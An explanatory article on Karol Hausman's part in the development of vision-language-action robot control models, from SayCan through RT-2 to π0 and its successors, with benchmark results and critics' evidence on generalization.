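# Karol Hausman's influence on vision-language-action models for robots, and the critics of the approach

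## How did robot control get from SayCan to RT-2 to π0, and what was Hausman's part?

Karol Hausman is a roboticist who co-founded and runs Physical Intelligence, which builds general-purpose control models for robots. Before that he was a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind and an adjunct professor at Stanford. The earliest publications listed on his web page are about object perception and flying robots, and from about 2016 the focus moves to robots that learn to handle objects. He co-authored SayCan (2022), RT-2 (2023) and π0 (2024), three systems that helped shift robot learning towards models first trained on text and images from the web.

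A policy is the program that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. For a robot arm, the policy takes in a camera image, outputs a small movement, and repeats with a new image. Engineers can write a policy by hand or use imitation learning, which trains it to copy recorded human demonstrations. Most recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, for instance with virtual-reality controllers. Collecting them is slow. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), the SayCan paper, reports 68,000 demonstrations from ten robots over eleven months.

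The web, by contrast, has billions of captioned pictures. Large language models learn from web text to predict what text comes next, and vision-language models (VLMs) also take images as input. Both pick up general knowledge that no robot dataset contains, such as what a sponge is for, but neither outputs movements.

### SayCan: choosing among skills

SayCan left the robot's movements to other programs. The robot had a fixed set of skills, each with a text label such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the table". When a person gave an instruction, PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), scored each label by how probable it was as the next step. PaLM scored only these labels, so it could not suggest using a vacuum cleaner if the robot had none.

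Those scores ignore the room the robot is in. SayCan therefore added a value function, a network that estimates from the camera image how likely a skill is to succeed at that moment. Google's team trained it by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The robot then carried out the skill with the highest product:

score = p(label is the right next step | instruction) × p(skill succeeds | current state)

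The multiplication relies on the simplifying assumption that a skill that succeeds advances the task with the probability the language model gives the skill's label, and that a skill that fails does not advance it at all.

Suppose someone reports a spilled drink and the robot is standing in an empty part of the room. The numbers here are invented:

| Skill | Useful for the instruction | Likely to succeed now | Product |
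|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

If the robot used the language score alone, it would try to pick up a sponge before finding one. Multiplying that score by the chance of success makes the robot look for a sponge first. The program then appends "find a sponge" to the text and scores all the labels again. Once the sponge is in view, the chance of picking it up rises, and the program selects that skill. The loop ends when the label "done" scores highest.

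Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, where the robot's skills had been trained, it chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of the instructions and completed 74% of them. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value function, it planned correctly for 67% of the instructions in the mock kitchen. When the team gave whole instructions to the imitation-learning policy, with no language model to break them into steps, the robot completed none of them.

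SayCan was limited, however, to skills the robot already had. The language model could choose and order those skills, but it did not control the arm. Much of what the robot could do also relied on conventional engineering. The robot was given the locations of objects in advance, put things down with a classical motion planner, and used learned control mainly for picking things up. When the team added drawer skills, the system planned all 21 test instructions correctly but executed only a third of them. Ahn and colleagues named the range and quality of the skills as the main bottleneck.

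### "Bitter lesson 2.0"

One SayCan experiment mattered a good deal to Hausman's later thinking. The team ran the same robot with two language models, PaLM and the 137-billion-parameter FLAN. With PaLM, 84% of plans were correct and 74% of executions succeeded, compared with 70% and 61% with FLAN. Using PaLM, the better language model, cut planning errors by about half and execution errors by a third, with no new robot data.

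In January 2023 Hausman generalized from this in a public thread on what he called "bitter lesson 2.0". The name plays on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that take advantage of growing computing power beat methods built on human expertise. Hausman argued that robotics should rely on large models from outside the field, because those models keep improving and robots improve with them. He predicted much more work of this kind, including from his own team.

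Hausman considered RT-1, a Google policy from late 2022 with only 35 million parameters, a partial exception because it drew much less on outside models. He thought it showed that a method from other fields, training a big transformer (the type of network behind language models) on labelled examples, also works for robots. RT-1 also supplied a way to write movements as whole numbers and a large set of kitchen demonstrations, both of which RT-2 needed.

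### RT-2: movements as tokens

Hausman later described the history of his field as a series of failed attempts to divide up the problem. In *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a Sequoia Capital podcast recorded in late 2025, he said engineers first tried to write rules for everything, then trained separate modules for perception, planning and control, but the fixed interfaces between the modules broke. Training one network from camera image to movement removed the interfaces, but it took enormous amounts of data and often failed at tasks that needed common sense. SayCan doesn't fit this account well, because its list of skill labels was also a fixed interface.

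In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained existing vision-language models to output the robot's movements directly, and named the result a vision-language-action (VLA) model. They used two families of Google models, PaLI-X (5 and 55 billion parameters) and PaLM-E (12 billion).

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers from a fixed vocabulary. To fit movements into that vocabulary, the team divided the range of each continuous quantity into 256 equal bins and gave each bin a token. One action then becomes a string of eight numbers, for example:

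1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255

The first value is a flag that marks whether the episode should end. The next three give the change from the gripper's current position along three axes, the following three give the change from its current rotation, and the last gives how far the gripper extends. The model's input is a camera image and a question about which action the robot should take for a given task. After the robot moves, the camera takes another picture and the model answers again.

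Training on robot data alone risks erasing what the model learned from the web, so the team mixed the original web data back in, with robot examples making up about half to two thirds of the mixture. Compared with training on robot data alone, this method, which they call co-fine-tuning, raised average success in unfamiliar conditions by about ten percentage points for the 55-billion-parameter model but only two for the 5-billion-parameter model. Starting from a web-pretrained VLM mattered far more, raising the 5-billion-parameter model's average from 9% when trained from scratch to 42%.

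Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2 with RT-1 on the same robot data. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 (55 billion) | RT-2 (12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| New objects, easy / hard | 31 / 43 | 70 / 62 | 84 / 76 |
| New backgrounds, easy / hard | 71 / 9 | 96 / 48 | 75 / 71 |
| New environments, easy / hard | 26 / 14 | 63 / 35 | 36 / 33 |
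| Average over new conditions | 32 | 62 | 62 |
| Instructions with new concepts | 17 | 60 | 40 |

Web knowledge roughly doubled success on unfamiliar tasks but made no difference on familiar ones. The 12-billion-parameter result calls for some caution because PaLM-E had already been trained on robot images that can resemble the test scenes, though not on the robots' movements.

The last row covers instructions that never occurred in the robot data and involve symbols, simple reasoning or people. The best-known is "move coke can to Taylor Swift", with photographs of three celebrities on the counter. On the celebrity instructions, the larger RT-2 succeeded 53% of the time and RT-1 20%. This is weak evidence by itself, because there were three instructions with five attempts each. RT-2 therefore succeeded eight times in fifteen, while a robot that reliably pushed the can to a random photograph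 would succeed about five times. The symbol tests, such as moving a can onto a picture of a heart, are stronger evidence of transfer from the web, with success rates of 82% for RT-2 and 16% for RT-1.

RT-2 could apply its pick-and-place skills to new things, but it learned no motions beyond those in the robot data, and it did poorly at folding a towel, wiping, or grasping an object by its handle. It was also slow. The models were too large to run on the robot, so the team ran them in a data centre and sent commands over the network. The 55-billion-parameter version produced one to three actions a second, and the 5-billion-parameter version about five.

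In a March 2026 interview reported by the newsletter Understanding AI, Hausman recalled "huge, huge excitement" over the Taylor Swift test, because the robot data had contained nothing about the singer. Later in the interview he called the demonstration "totally unimpressive". Both descriptions fit the evidence, since the choice of target was new but the motion was a clumsy version of something robots had done for years.

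He also concluded that Google was the wrong place to continue, saying the problem could not be solved as "priority number 20 in another organization". He became chief executive of Physical Intelligence, which he co-founded with four other members of the RT-2 team and two people from outside Google. According to Understanding AI, the founders looked for investors who would not press a research company for early revenue.

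### π0: continuous movement in chunks

The company's first model, π0, kept the web-trained VLM and replaced the action tokens. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) started from PaliGemma, an open VLM with 3 billion parameters, and added an "action expert" of 300 million parameters that they trained from scratch. The VLM processes two or three camera images and the instruction. The action expert processes the robot's joint angles and produces the movements, using the VLM's internal representations.

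π0 outputs an action chunk, a sequence of 50 future movements produced at once. It uses flow matching, which generates continuous values by moving random noise step by step towards realistic data. Generating the chunk one token at a time, as RT-2 does, would be impractical because a two-armed robot in the study needs 14 numbers per movement, or 700 tokens per chunk.

Take a recorded chunk of movements, A, and a chunk of random numbers of the same size, ε. During training the computer blends them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

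X = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the blend X is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded motion. As τ grows, X moves in a straight line from one to the other, with velocity A − ε. The network v receives X, τ and the observation o (images, instruction and joint angles), and learns to predict that velocity by minimizing the squared error:

‖v(X, τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

The paper prints the target as ε − A, but its own rule for generating movements only works with the sign given here. When the robot is running there is no recorded chunk to aim for. The program draws fresh noise and repeats one small step ten times, with τ rising from 0 to 1:

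X ← X + 0.1 × v(X, τ, o)

In a toy example with a single number, if the noise is −0.2 and the correct movement is 0.8, the velocity is 1.0, and ten steps of 0.1 cover the distance. The method also works when there are several good solutions. If demonstrators sometimes passed an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, different random starts can lead to either path, whereas a network trained to predict the average movement would steer the robot into the obstacle.

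One π0 chunk covers one second of motion at 50 actions a second. The large RT-2 produced one to three actions a second, and the small one about five. The higher rate is the main reason π0 moves smoothly, but it does not make π0 react faster. Robots running at 50 actions a second carry out 25 actions from each chunk, or half a second of motion, before the model receives new images. The small RT-2 used a new image for each of its five actions a second. Computing speed did not prevent π0 from updating more often, since one chunk took 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. The team had tried blending overlapping chunks, but this made performance worse.

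π0 also had far more robot data. The company's own recordings came to 903 million timesteps, about 10,000 hours, from seven robot configurations and 68 broadly defined tasks such as clearing a table. Public datasets, among them the multi-laboratory collection Open X-Embodiment, made up 9.1% of the training mixture. Training one model on robots with different bodies, or cross-embodiment training, requires a common format, so the team padded every robot's movements with zeros to the 18 numbers of the largest one. They also reduced the weight of the most heavily recorded tasks: a task with a hundred times more data than another counted only about seven times as much.

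The training ran in two phases, as it does for chatbots. The first was broad and included mistakes and recoveries, on the reasoning that a robot trained only on flawless examples never learns to recover from an error. The second used between 5 and more than 100 hours of cleaner demonstrations for a particular task.

For the main comparison, Black and colleagues trained two earlier models on the same data mixture: OpenVLA, an open VLA with 7 billion parameters that outputs action tokens, and Octo, a much smaller model without a VLM. After the first training phase alone, π0 scored highest on all five test tasks, including shirt folding and grocery bagging. It had trained for longer than the other two, but a version trained for only 160,000 steps, no more than either of them, still outperformed both. The developer ran the tests itself, with ten attempts per task, and OpenVLA was poorly suited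 to the mixture because it could not produce action chunks.

A less prominent result from the same test complicates "bitter lesson 2.0". The team also built a smaller model, with 470 million parameters, that did not start from a VLM. It too outperformed OpenVLA, which was built on one. So on these tasks, how a model produced movements could matter more than what it had learned from web data. The full π0 beat the smaller model and followed spoken-style commands much better, which suggests that VLM training helps. But π0 was also seven times larger, and the team acknowledges that it could not separate the two effects.

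π0 kept SayCan's division of labour as an option. For long jobs, a separate VLM could break "bus the table" into commands such as "pick up the napkin", a method the paper compares to SayCan. π0 carried out these commands with one network, where SayCan had used a list of separate skills. Commands from the VLM improved performance, though less than commands from a human expert did.

Hausman told Sequoia Capital that π0 had basically shown that if people can collect data for a task on any robot, a model should be able to learn and automate it. The π0 paper is more guarded. After task-specific training, the model earned more than half of the maximum score on each of the hardest tasks, but the paper says that not all tasks worked reliably and that it was unclear how much data near-perfect performance would take.

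### Hausman's share of the work

The SayCan paper has 45 authors, RT-2 has 54 and π0 has 24. The two Google papers list them alphabetically, so the order doesn't reflect how much each person contributed, but all three papers include statements of who did what.

Hausman's role is clearest in SayCan. He co-led the project with Kanishka Rao, helped develop the method, trained some of the underlying policies and helped write the paper. He had also been a senior author of MT-Opt, the 2021 reinforcement-learning system that SayCan's value functions were built on. But according to the paper's contribution statement, Brian Ichter initiated and led the SayCan algorithm, and Fei Xia led its implementation on the robot.

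The RT-2 paper lists Hausman as one of 23 people under network architecture and one of 12 under leadership. It also lists him under writing, but not under training and evaluation. The π0 paper lists him under robot software and writing, and credits the model design to Kevin Black, Ichter, Sergey Levine, Karl Pertsch, Lucy Shi and Quan Vuong.

These author lists show that Hausman was not the sole inventor of any of the three systems. They also show continuity between the systems, since he is one of only five authors on all three papers, with Noah Brown, Chelsea Finn, Ichter and Levine. They are weak evidence of some of the work a project leader or chief executive does, such as choosing which problem to pursue, hiring people and raising money. The evidence for that part of his role is mostly his own account, along with his public argument for building on outside models, which he made six months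 before RT-2 appeared.

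## Who took up the approach, and how much of that traces to Hausman?

Google described how RT-2 worked but did not release the model. Other groups took up the approach by training on a shared dataset and building their own models from the published methods. Several members of the RT-2 team also continued the approach at a new company.

### Shared data

In October 2023, three months after RT-2, a Google-organized collaboration of more than 170 authors, including Hausman, published a large-scale test of cross-embodiment training. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories, with over a million recorded episodes from 22 kinds of robot. The collaboration then retrained RT-1 and RT-2 on data from nine robot arms and named the new models RT-1-X and RT-2-X.

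The team did little to standardize the data from different robots. It picked one camera view per dataset and described every movement with seven numbers for the gripper's position, rotation and opening. It did not align the coordinate systems, so the same seven numbers could produce quite different motions on two robots.

Laboratories with little data of their own gained the most. RT-1-X outperformed the laboratory's own method on four of five small datasets, and its average success rate was 50% higher. Where a robot already had a large dataset, the success rates, in percent, were:

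| Test | RT-1, that dataset only | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm at Stanford | 40 | 27 | 50 |
| WidowX arm at Berkeley | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Google robot | 92 | 73 | 91 |

RT-1-X did worse with the pooled data, apparently because the model was too small to absorb it. RT-2-X, which has 55 billion parameters, did not do worse, but it clearly beat RT-1 in only one of the three tests.

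Better evidence for cross-embodiment training comes from skills that appear in the WidowX recordings but not in the Google robot's. On the Google robot, RT-2 succeeded at these skills 27% of the time and RT-2-X 76%. When the team left out the main WidowX dataset, RT-2-X fell to 43%, so most of the gain came from data recorded on a different robot. The pooled data did not help with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, where RT-2 scored 62% and RT-2-X 61%. The team also did not test robots that were missing from the training data.

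In the study, a 5-billion-parameter RT-2-X that started from a web-trained VLM succeeded at 49% of the transferred skills, while the same network trained from scratch succeeded at none. This comparison supports Hausman's "bitter lesson 2.0" more clearly than anything in the π0 paper.

The dataset has outlasted the RT-X models. π0, OpenVLA and NVIDIA's GR00T N1 all trained on parts of it, and *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), an open robot and model design, used no other data for pretraining. The laboratories that recorded the episodes deserve much of the credit. Pooling data across robots was also an older idea. O'Neill and colleagues point to RoboNet, a multi-robot dataset from 2019 whose authors include Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn but not Hausman.

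### What later models kept and changed

*OpenVLA* (2024) follows RT-2 most closely. Its team, from Stanford, Berkeley, Google DeepMind, Physical Intelligence and other institutions, kept RT-2's 256 bins and wrote the action tokens over the least-used tokens in the vocabulary. The team made a small improvement by spreading the bins over the middle 98% of recorded values, so that a few extreme movements could not stretch the range and make every other movement coarser. They switched to an open VLM, trained it on 970,000 episodes from Open X-Embodiment, and released the weights and code.

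OpenVLA beat RT-2-X by 16.5 percentage points across 29 tasks, with about an eighth of the parameters. The advantage came mainly from tests on the WidowX arm, and the two models were about equal on Google's robot. RT-2-X was better at following instructions that relied on concepts from the web. The OpenVLA team attributes its lead partly to training on nearly three times as many episodes and cleaning them more carefully, so the result reflects the robot data as much as RT-2's design.

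The release probably mattered more than the score. The team found that it could adapt OpenVLA to a new task in 10 to 15 hours on a single data-centre graphics processor, training only 1.4% as many parameters as the model contains. A university laboratory can afford this, and *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that many later projects built on OpenVLA. Less than a year after the release, OpenVLA's best-known successor, OpenVLA-OFT, replaced the action tokens inherited from RT-2 with continuous values, which it generates in chunks (*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025).

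Google DeepMind's successor to RT-2, *Gemini Robotics* (2025), also moved to chunks. It is still a large VLM trained on a mixture of robot and web data, and it starts from Gemini 2.0. The main change addresses RT-2's slowness. A large network in the cloud processes the images and the instruction, and a small decoder on the robot's computer helps turn the result into movements. A camera image takes about a quarter of a second to affect the robot's motion, but each chunk holds several movements, so the robot can still act 50 times a second.

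Without task-specific training, Gemini Robotics succeeded more than 80% of the time on half of 20 tasks, which included folding trousers and stacking measuring cups. Google's team compared it with π0, whose trained weights Physical Intelligence had released publicly (as it later did for π0's successor, π0.5). The team retrained π0 on Google's robot data. The retrained version outperformed the public one, but Gemini Robotics still beat it. The gap was clearest with new objects and detailed descriptions. π0 moved correctly towards familiar objects but struggled with phrases such as "top black container".

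Both models had the same mix of robot data, so this is some evidence that a stronger VLM makes a better robot. But the test is not clean, because the models differed in design as well as size, and Google ran the comparison itself. The comparison also shows how quickly π0 became a standard for others to beat. By July 2026 the Gemini Robotics family had reached ER 2, a reasoning model that tracks the progress of a task and can coordinate several robots.

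NVIDIA borrowed more directly from π0. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes an open model for humanoid robots that combines a web-trained VLM with a second network, which generates action chunks by flow matching. The paper credits Black and colleagues for how it picks the blending proportion τ during training. It also repeats the sign error in π0's printed training target, so NVIDIA's team very likely took the equations from the π0 paper.

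GR00T N1 has a separate small input and output network for each type of robot body, whereas π0 pads every robot's movements to the same length. It also connects the VLM to the action network more loosely than π0 does, which makes either one easier to replace.

The larger difference is in the data. NVIDIA had only 88 hours of its own teleoperated humanoid recordings. It trained video generators on them to produce 827 hours of artificial robot video, and ran simulations that produced the equivalent of 6,500 hours of demonstrations in 11 hours. It also used videos of people. These contain no robot commands, so another network compared earlier and later frames to produce substitutes for the missing commands.

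On a real humanoid, GR00T N1 averaged 77% success, against 46% for Diffusion Policy, a smaller method without a VLM. With a tenth of the task data, the figures were 43% and 10%. NVIDIA did not compare the model with π0, so the results don't show whether its changes improved on π0. NVIDIA later described version N1.6 as a "reasoning" VLA for full-body control, then released N1.7 in early access with a commercial licence.

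According to Understanding AI, Google, Nvidia, Hugging Face, Xiaomi, ByteDance and Agibot have also announced VLAs that generate action chunks with diffusion or flow matching, which are closely related methods.

### Students, colleagues and co-founders

Hausman co-taught CS 224R, Stanford's course on deep reinforcement learning, and his publication list suggests that he also guided younger researchers. He is the last author, usually the senior one in robotics, on Abhishek Gupta's *Relay Policy Learning* (2019), Archit Sharma's *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2020) and two papers led by Kaylee Burns (2022 and 2023). Authorship alone does not establish that he was their doctoral supervisor. These papers also do not show how VLAs spread, because they cover reinforcement learning, imitation learning and visual representations, and none of them involves training a VLM to output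 movements.

The people who carried the approach from Google to Physical Intelligence were Hausman's peers or senior to him. The four members of the RT-2 team who founded the company with him were Finn, Levine, Brian Ichter and Quan Vuong. Levine, also a professor at Berkeley, is the last author of a 2017 paper on which Hausman was one of three joint first authors, so Levine probably had some influence on Hausman.

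OpenVLA is weak evidence that the approach had persuaded outsiders, because Finn, Levine, Vuong and Karl Pertsch co-wrote it as well as RT-2 and π0. Hausman did not co-write OpenVLA. NVIDIA's adoption is better evidence, but it isn't fully independent either, because GR00T N1's two research leads, Jim Fan and Yuke Zhu, both co-wrote *Open X-Embodiment*.

### What came from elsewhere

Much of what sets π0 apart from RT-2 came from other researchers. In 2023, Cheng Chi and colleagues introduced Diffusion Policy, which already generated a short sequence of continuous movements from noise. Flow matching came from general machine-learning research by Yaron Lipman and colleagues in 2022. For action chunks, both *Gemini Robotics* and *GR00T N1* cite a 2023 paper by Tony Zhao and colleagues, who included Levine and Finn but not Hausman.

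A test in *OpenVLA* shows why it made sense to combine the two lines of work. Diffusion Policy, trained from scratch on 10 to 150 demonstrations, matched or beat OpenVLA on narrow tasks with a single instruction, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, and moved more smoothly. OpenVLA did better when tasks involved several objects and the robot had to follow the wording of the instruction. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes how Octo, before π0, combined a diffusion component with training on Open X-Embodiment data. Octo did not use a VLM, and π0's contribution was to combine continuous action chunks with a web-trained VLM and far more robot data.

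Little of the technical lineage therefore traces to Hausman in particular, beyond his part in SayCan and his early case for outside models. As chief executive of Physical Intelligence, he also shares responsibility for its openness. The company has released model weights and published at least ten papers, by Understanding AI's count. This openness probably did more to spread the approach than any single component he worked on. Someone else would quite likely have tried the central idea anyway, since Google was working on both language models and robots, and Understanding AI calls combining them an obvious research direction.

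### Will world action models replace VLAs?

By 2026 the most prominent challenge to VLAs came from Fan, who had adopted them himself. In an April talk he argued that world action models, which learn to predict future video together with the robot's actions, would replace VLAs, and he showed a meme suggesting that VLAs were dead. VLAs start from models trained on text and still images, which contain little information about how things move. Fan wants to train mainly on video, especially video people record with head-mounted cameras.

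Fan had co-authored a paper that February on DreamZero, an NVIDIA model trained on several hundred hours of video of teleoperated robots and the commands that moved them. It predicts the next video frame and the next action from the preceding ones, and it can control more than one kind of robot. NVIDIA then previewed GR00T N2, a world action model that builds on DreamZero, and said it succeeds at new tasks in new environments more than twice as often as leading VLAs. That figure is NVIDIA's own, but the preview shows that the company was prepared to change the basic design of its robot models.

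Video companies are entering the field too. Runway announced a world action model called Praxis-1 around the start of October 2026 but had published no success rates for it, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026).

Generating video is slow, so Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Without Seeing*, run a video network once and pass its internal state to a small action network, without producing any pictures. Their system takes 89 milliseconds per decision, close to π0's 73, though on different hardware.

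Their experiments also suggest that predicting the future helps much more when the forecast is trained to emphasize changes that matter for the robot's actions. On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test that varies conditions such as camera position and lighting, their starting model succeeded 54% of the time. Giving the action network access to the video network's forecast raised this to 59%, and adding the training for emphasis raised it to 77%.

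Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has a more basic objection, that methods from language do not carry over to robots. Text uses a limited set of symbols, so a model can assign a probability to every possible next one. The physical world is continuous and full of details that nobody can predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun therefore favours models that predict an abstract summary of what will happen.

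RT-2 and π0 partly support LeCun's argument, since RT-2 learned no new motions from web data and π0 replaced language-style tokens with continuous values. But his argument applies equally to models that predict every pixel of a video, and the design by Huang and colleagues is a step toward what he recommends.

Levine thinks the two camps are closer than they appear. Asked about world action models in April 2026, he gave the example of planning a trip from San Francisco to New York. He might imagine picking up his car keys or taking a plane, but not his exact seat. The further ahead he thinks, the more abstract the plan becomes. In his view, language models, VLMs and video models are all "just operating with different abstractions", and a capable robot will need many of them. Physical Intelligence has a commercial interest in this answer, but its π0.7 model does combine the two approaches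 by generating images of the next subgoal.

Hausman's "bitter lesson 2.0" could hold even if Fan is right, because video models are also large models from outside robotics. Huang and colleagues built their model on Wan2.1, a general video generator, and it still generates the robot's movements in chunks by flow matching, as π0 does.

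## Do these models handle what they were not trained on, and can the tests show it?

Critics of VLAs say the models do well close to their training data and fail outside it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, blame "rote memorization of action sequences and environment layouts". How far this is true depends on whether the object, the room, the robot body or the task is new to the robot. RT-2 had already made progress on new objects. New tasks are harder because they can require a series of movements that nobody has recorded. Physical Intelligence addressed new rooms with π0.5 in 2025, and new tasks and new combinations of robot and task with π0.7 in April 2026.

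### New homes: π0.5

π0.5 builds on π0. Given camera images and a general command such as "clean the bedroom", it first writes a short subtask, for example "pick up the pillow", and then generates an action chunk for it. One network does both steps.

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used about 400 hours of recordings from mobile two-armed robots in homes, which made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first training phase. The rest came from other robots, web images with text, and similar sources.

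The team then took the robots to three real homes that were not in the training data. The chores were putting items in a drawer, dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket, and the robots attempted each one ten times in each home. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. Black and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeded consistently in every home, on jobs that often took two to five minutes. It still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times.

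To test how the number of homes affects performance, the team trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms. Each version was trained on the same number of different examples, so adding locations increased the variety of the data but not the amount. Scores generally rose with the number of locations, and the 104-location version did about as well as one whose training data included the test rooms. This is good evidence that the model doesn't simply memorize rooms, since a model that relied on memorized layouts should have done much better when trained on the test rooms. However, the chores in the test were similar to those in the training data.

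The same study helps to separate new rooms from new objects. When Black and colleagues removed the web data, the average score on the chores did not change significantly, but the robot became much worse at handling types of object missing from its robot data. Removing the data from other robots hurt performance on both. These results qualify Hausman's "bitter lesson 2.0" but don't refute it. Varied robot data did more than extra web data to get chores done in a new room, though every version still started from a web-trained VLM.

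### Learning from flawed recordings: π0.7

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, and Hausman is one of its 87 authors. Its main innovation is a way to use recordings that earlier teams often threw away, such as clumsy demonstrations, failed attempts and test runs by older models. A model trained on all of these without distinction tends to average good and bad ways of doing a task. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, kept the flawed recordings and described each one in the prompt, the input that tells the model what to do.

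The prompt's text can state the overall task, the current step, the length of the recording, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot is making a mistake. When the robot is working, the prompt always asks for a quality score of 5, no mistakes and a fairly fast pace. The model can therefore learn from a clumsy recording without copying its clumsiness.

Some prompts also contain subgoal images, which show what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later or at the end of the step. A separate 14-billion-parameter image generator produces them while the robot works, using the current view and the step's text. An image can show how to grasp a fridge's handle, which the words "open the fridge door" don't specify.

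To test the labels on laundry folding, the team trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them, with and without the labels for quality, speed and mistakes. The model trained with labels kept improving as the team added data, even though the average quality fell, while the poorer recordings could make the model trained without labels worse.

### The air fryer

Physical Intelligence had collected no demonstrations of loading an air fryer when it asked a robot running π0.7 to put a sweet potato in one. According to *π0.7* (2026), the company's announcement of the model, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. The robot did much better when a person talked it through the steps, such as opening the air fryer and picking up the sweet potato.

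After several coaching sessions, the team used the spoken steps to train a second version of the model to issue the commands, with no new teleoperation. The robot could then do the task without a person coaching it, about as well as with live coaching.

The company then searched its training data for the source of the skill. It eventually found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in a home, and related material in DROID, a public dataset recorded with a different robot arm. None of this looked much like the test.

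So the robot had some experience with air fryers, but the company found no recording that it could simply have copied. This is evidence that π0.7 can apply familiar kinds of steps, such as opening, grasping and inserting, to an appliance it had little training on. It is much weaker evidence that the model can plan a new task, because the robot failed to finish when given a single instruction and no coaching. In the coached runs, a person chose the steps and their order, and the later autonomous runs relied on what people had taught it.

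Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure which tasks are new to a model trained on so much data. They argue that "remixing" old skills is the essence of compositional generalization anyway. The definition is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to check, since even the company needed a long search to find the most similar training recordings.

A more controlled experiment supports the claim better. π0.7 can do some short unfamiliar tasks without coaching, such as scooping rice into a cooker or wiping headphones. The team retrained it once without the most varied fifth of its robot data and once without a random fifth. Removing the varied data hurt performance on short unfamiliar tasks far more, so the model benefits on new tasks from the variety of tasks in its data as well as the amount of data.

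### Folding shirts on the UR5e

The company also tested π0.7 on a pair of UR5e arms, which are heavy industrial machines. The model had trained on UR5e data from other jobs, but all the folding data came from other robots, mostly smaller and lighter ones, so only the combination of robot and task was new.

When given subgoal images, π0.7 folded T-shirts on the UR5e. People operating the smaller robot often tilted the gripper, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, so it was not just replaying recorded motions.

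Ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same task by teleoperation, three times each. They had an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots, but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e and got no warm-up. Their success rate was 80.6%, compared with 80% for π0.7. When scored on partial progress, the operators got 90.9% and π0.7 got 85.6%.

This is an impressive result for a robot with no folding data of its own. But it compares π0.7 with experts on their first few tries, who would probably improve with practice. The human figure also doesn't quite fit 30 attempts, because 24 successes would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%.

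### What happens when a benchmark changes

The critics' evidence comes largely from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks on which many VLA developers report results. Zhou and colleagues point out that its test tasks have the same instructions, objects and goals as the training tasks, with only slight changes in starting positions. Scores are now close to the maximum. *VLA-Δ* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 96.9% for π0.5 and 97.0% for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7.

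Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven features of these tasks, one at a time. Success rates for three of the ten models, in percent, were:

| Condition | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
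| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 |

π0 coped fairly well with a change of lighting or background, but almost always failed when the arm started in a different pose. Some of the weakness comes from the robot's equipment. With a camera on its wrist, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time after the main camera moved, and a version without the wrist camera managed only 16.8%.

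OpenVLA-OFT's good score on reworded instructions is misleading. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, the model did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, its success rate fell almost to zero, and it tended to carry out the original task instead.

Zhou and colleagues found the same behavior in *LIBERO-PRO*, which changes objects, starting positions, instructions, tasks and surroundings. In their examples, a robot reached for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there, and carried out its usual task when the instruction was gibberish. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 almost always failed when objects were moved farther or the task changed. π0.5 did somewhat better, succeeding 38% of the time in one group of tasks with moved objects, where the other two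 scored zero.

In one of their tests, a model could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed to combine these skills when a single instruction required both.

These failures are serious, but training on LIBERO partly causes them, because a model can ignore the instructions and still score well if the scene alone reveals the task. Ai and colleagues describe the same problem in their own data, and they tested π0.7 on instructions that contradict its training, such as putting dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6. The company and its critics largely agree about the cause, and the company has some evidence that richer prompts and more varied data reduce the problem.

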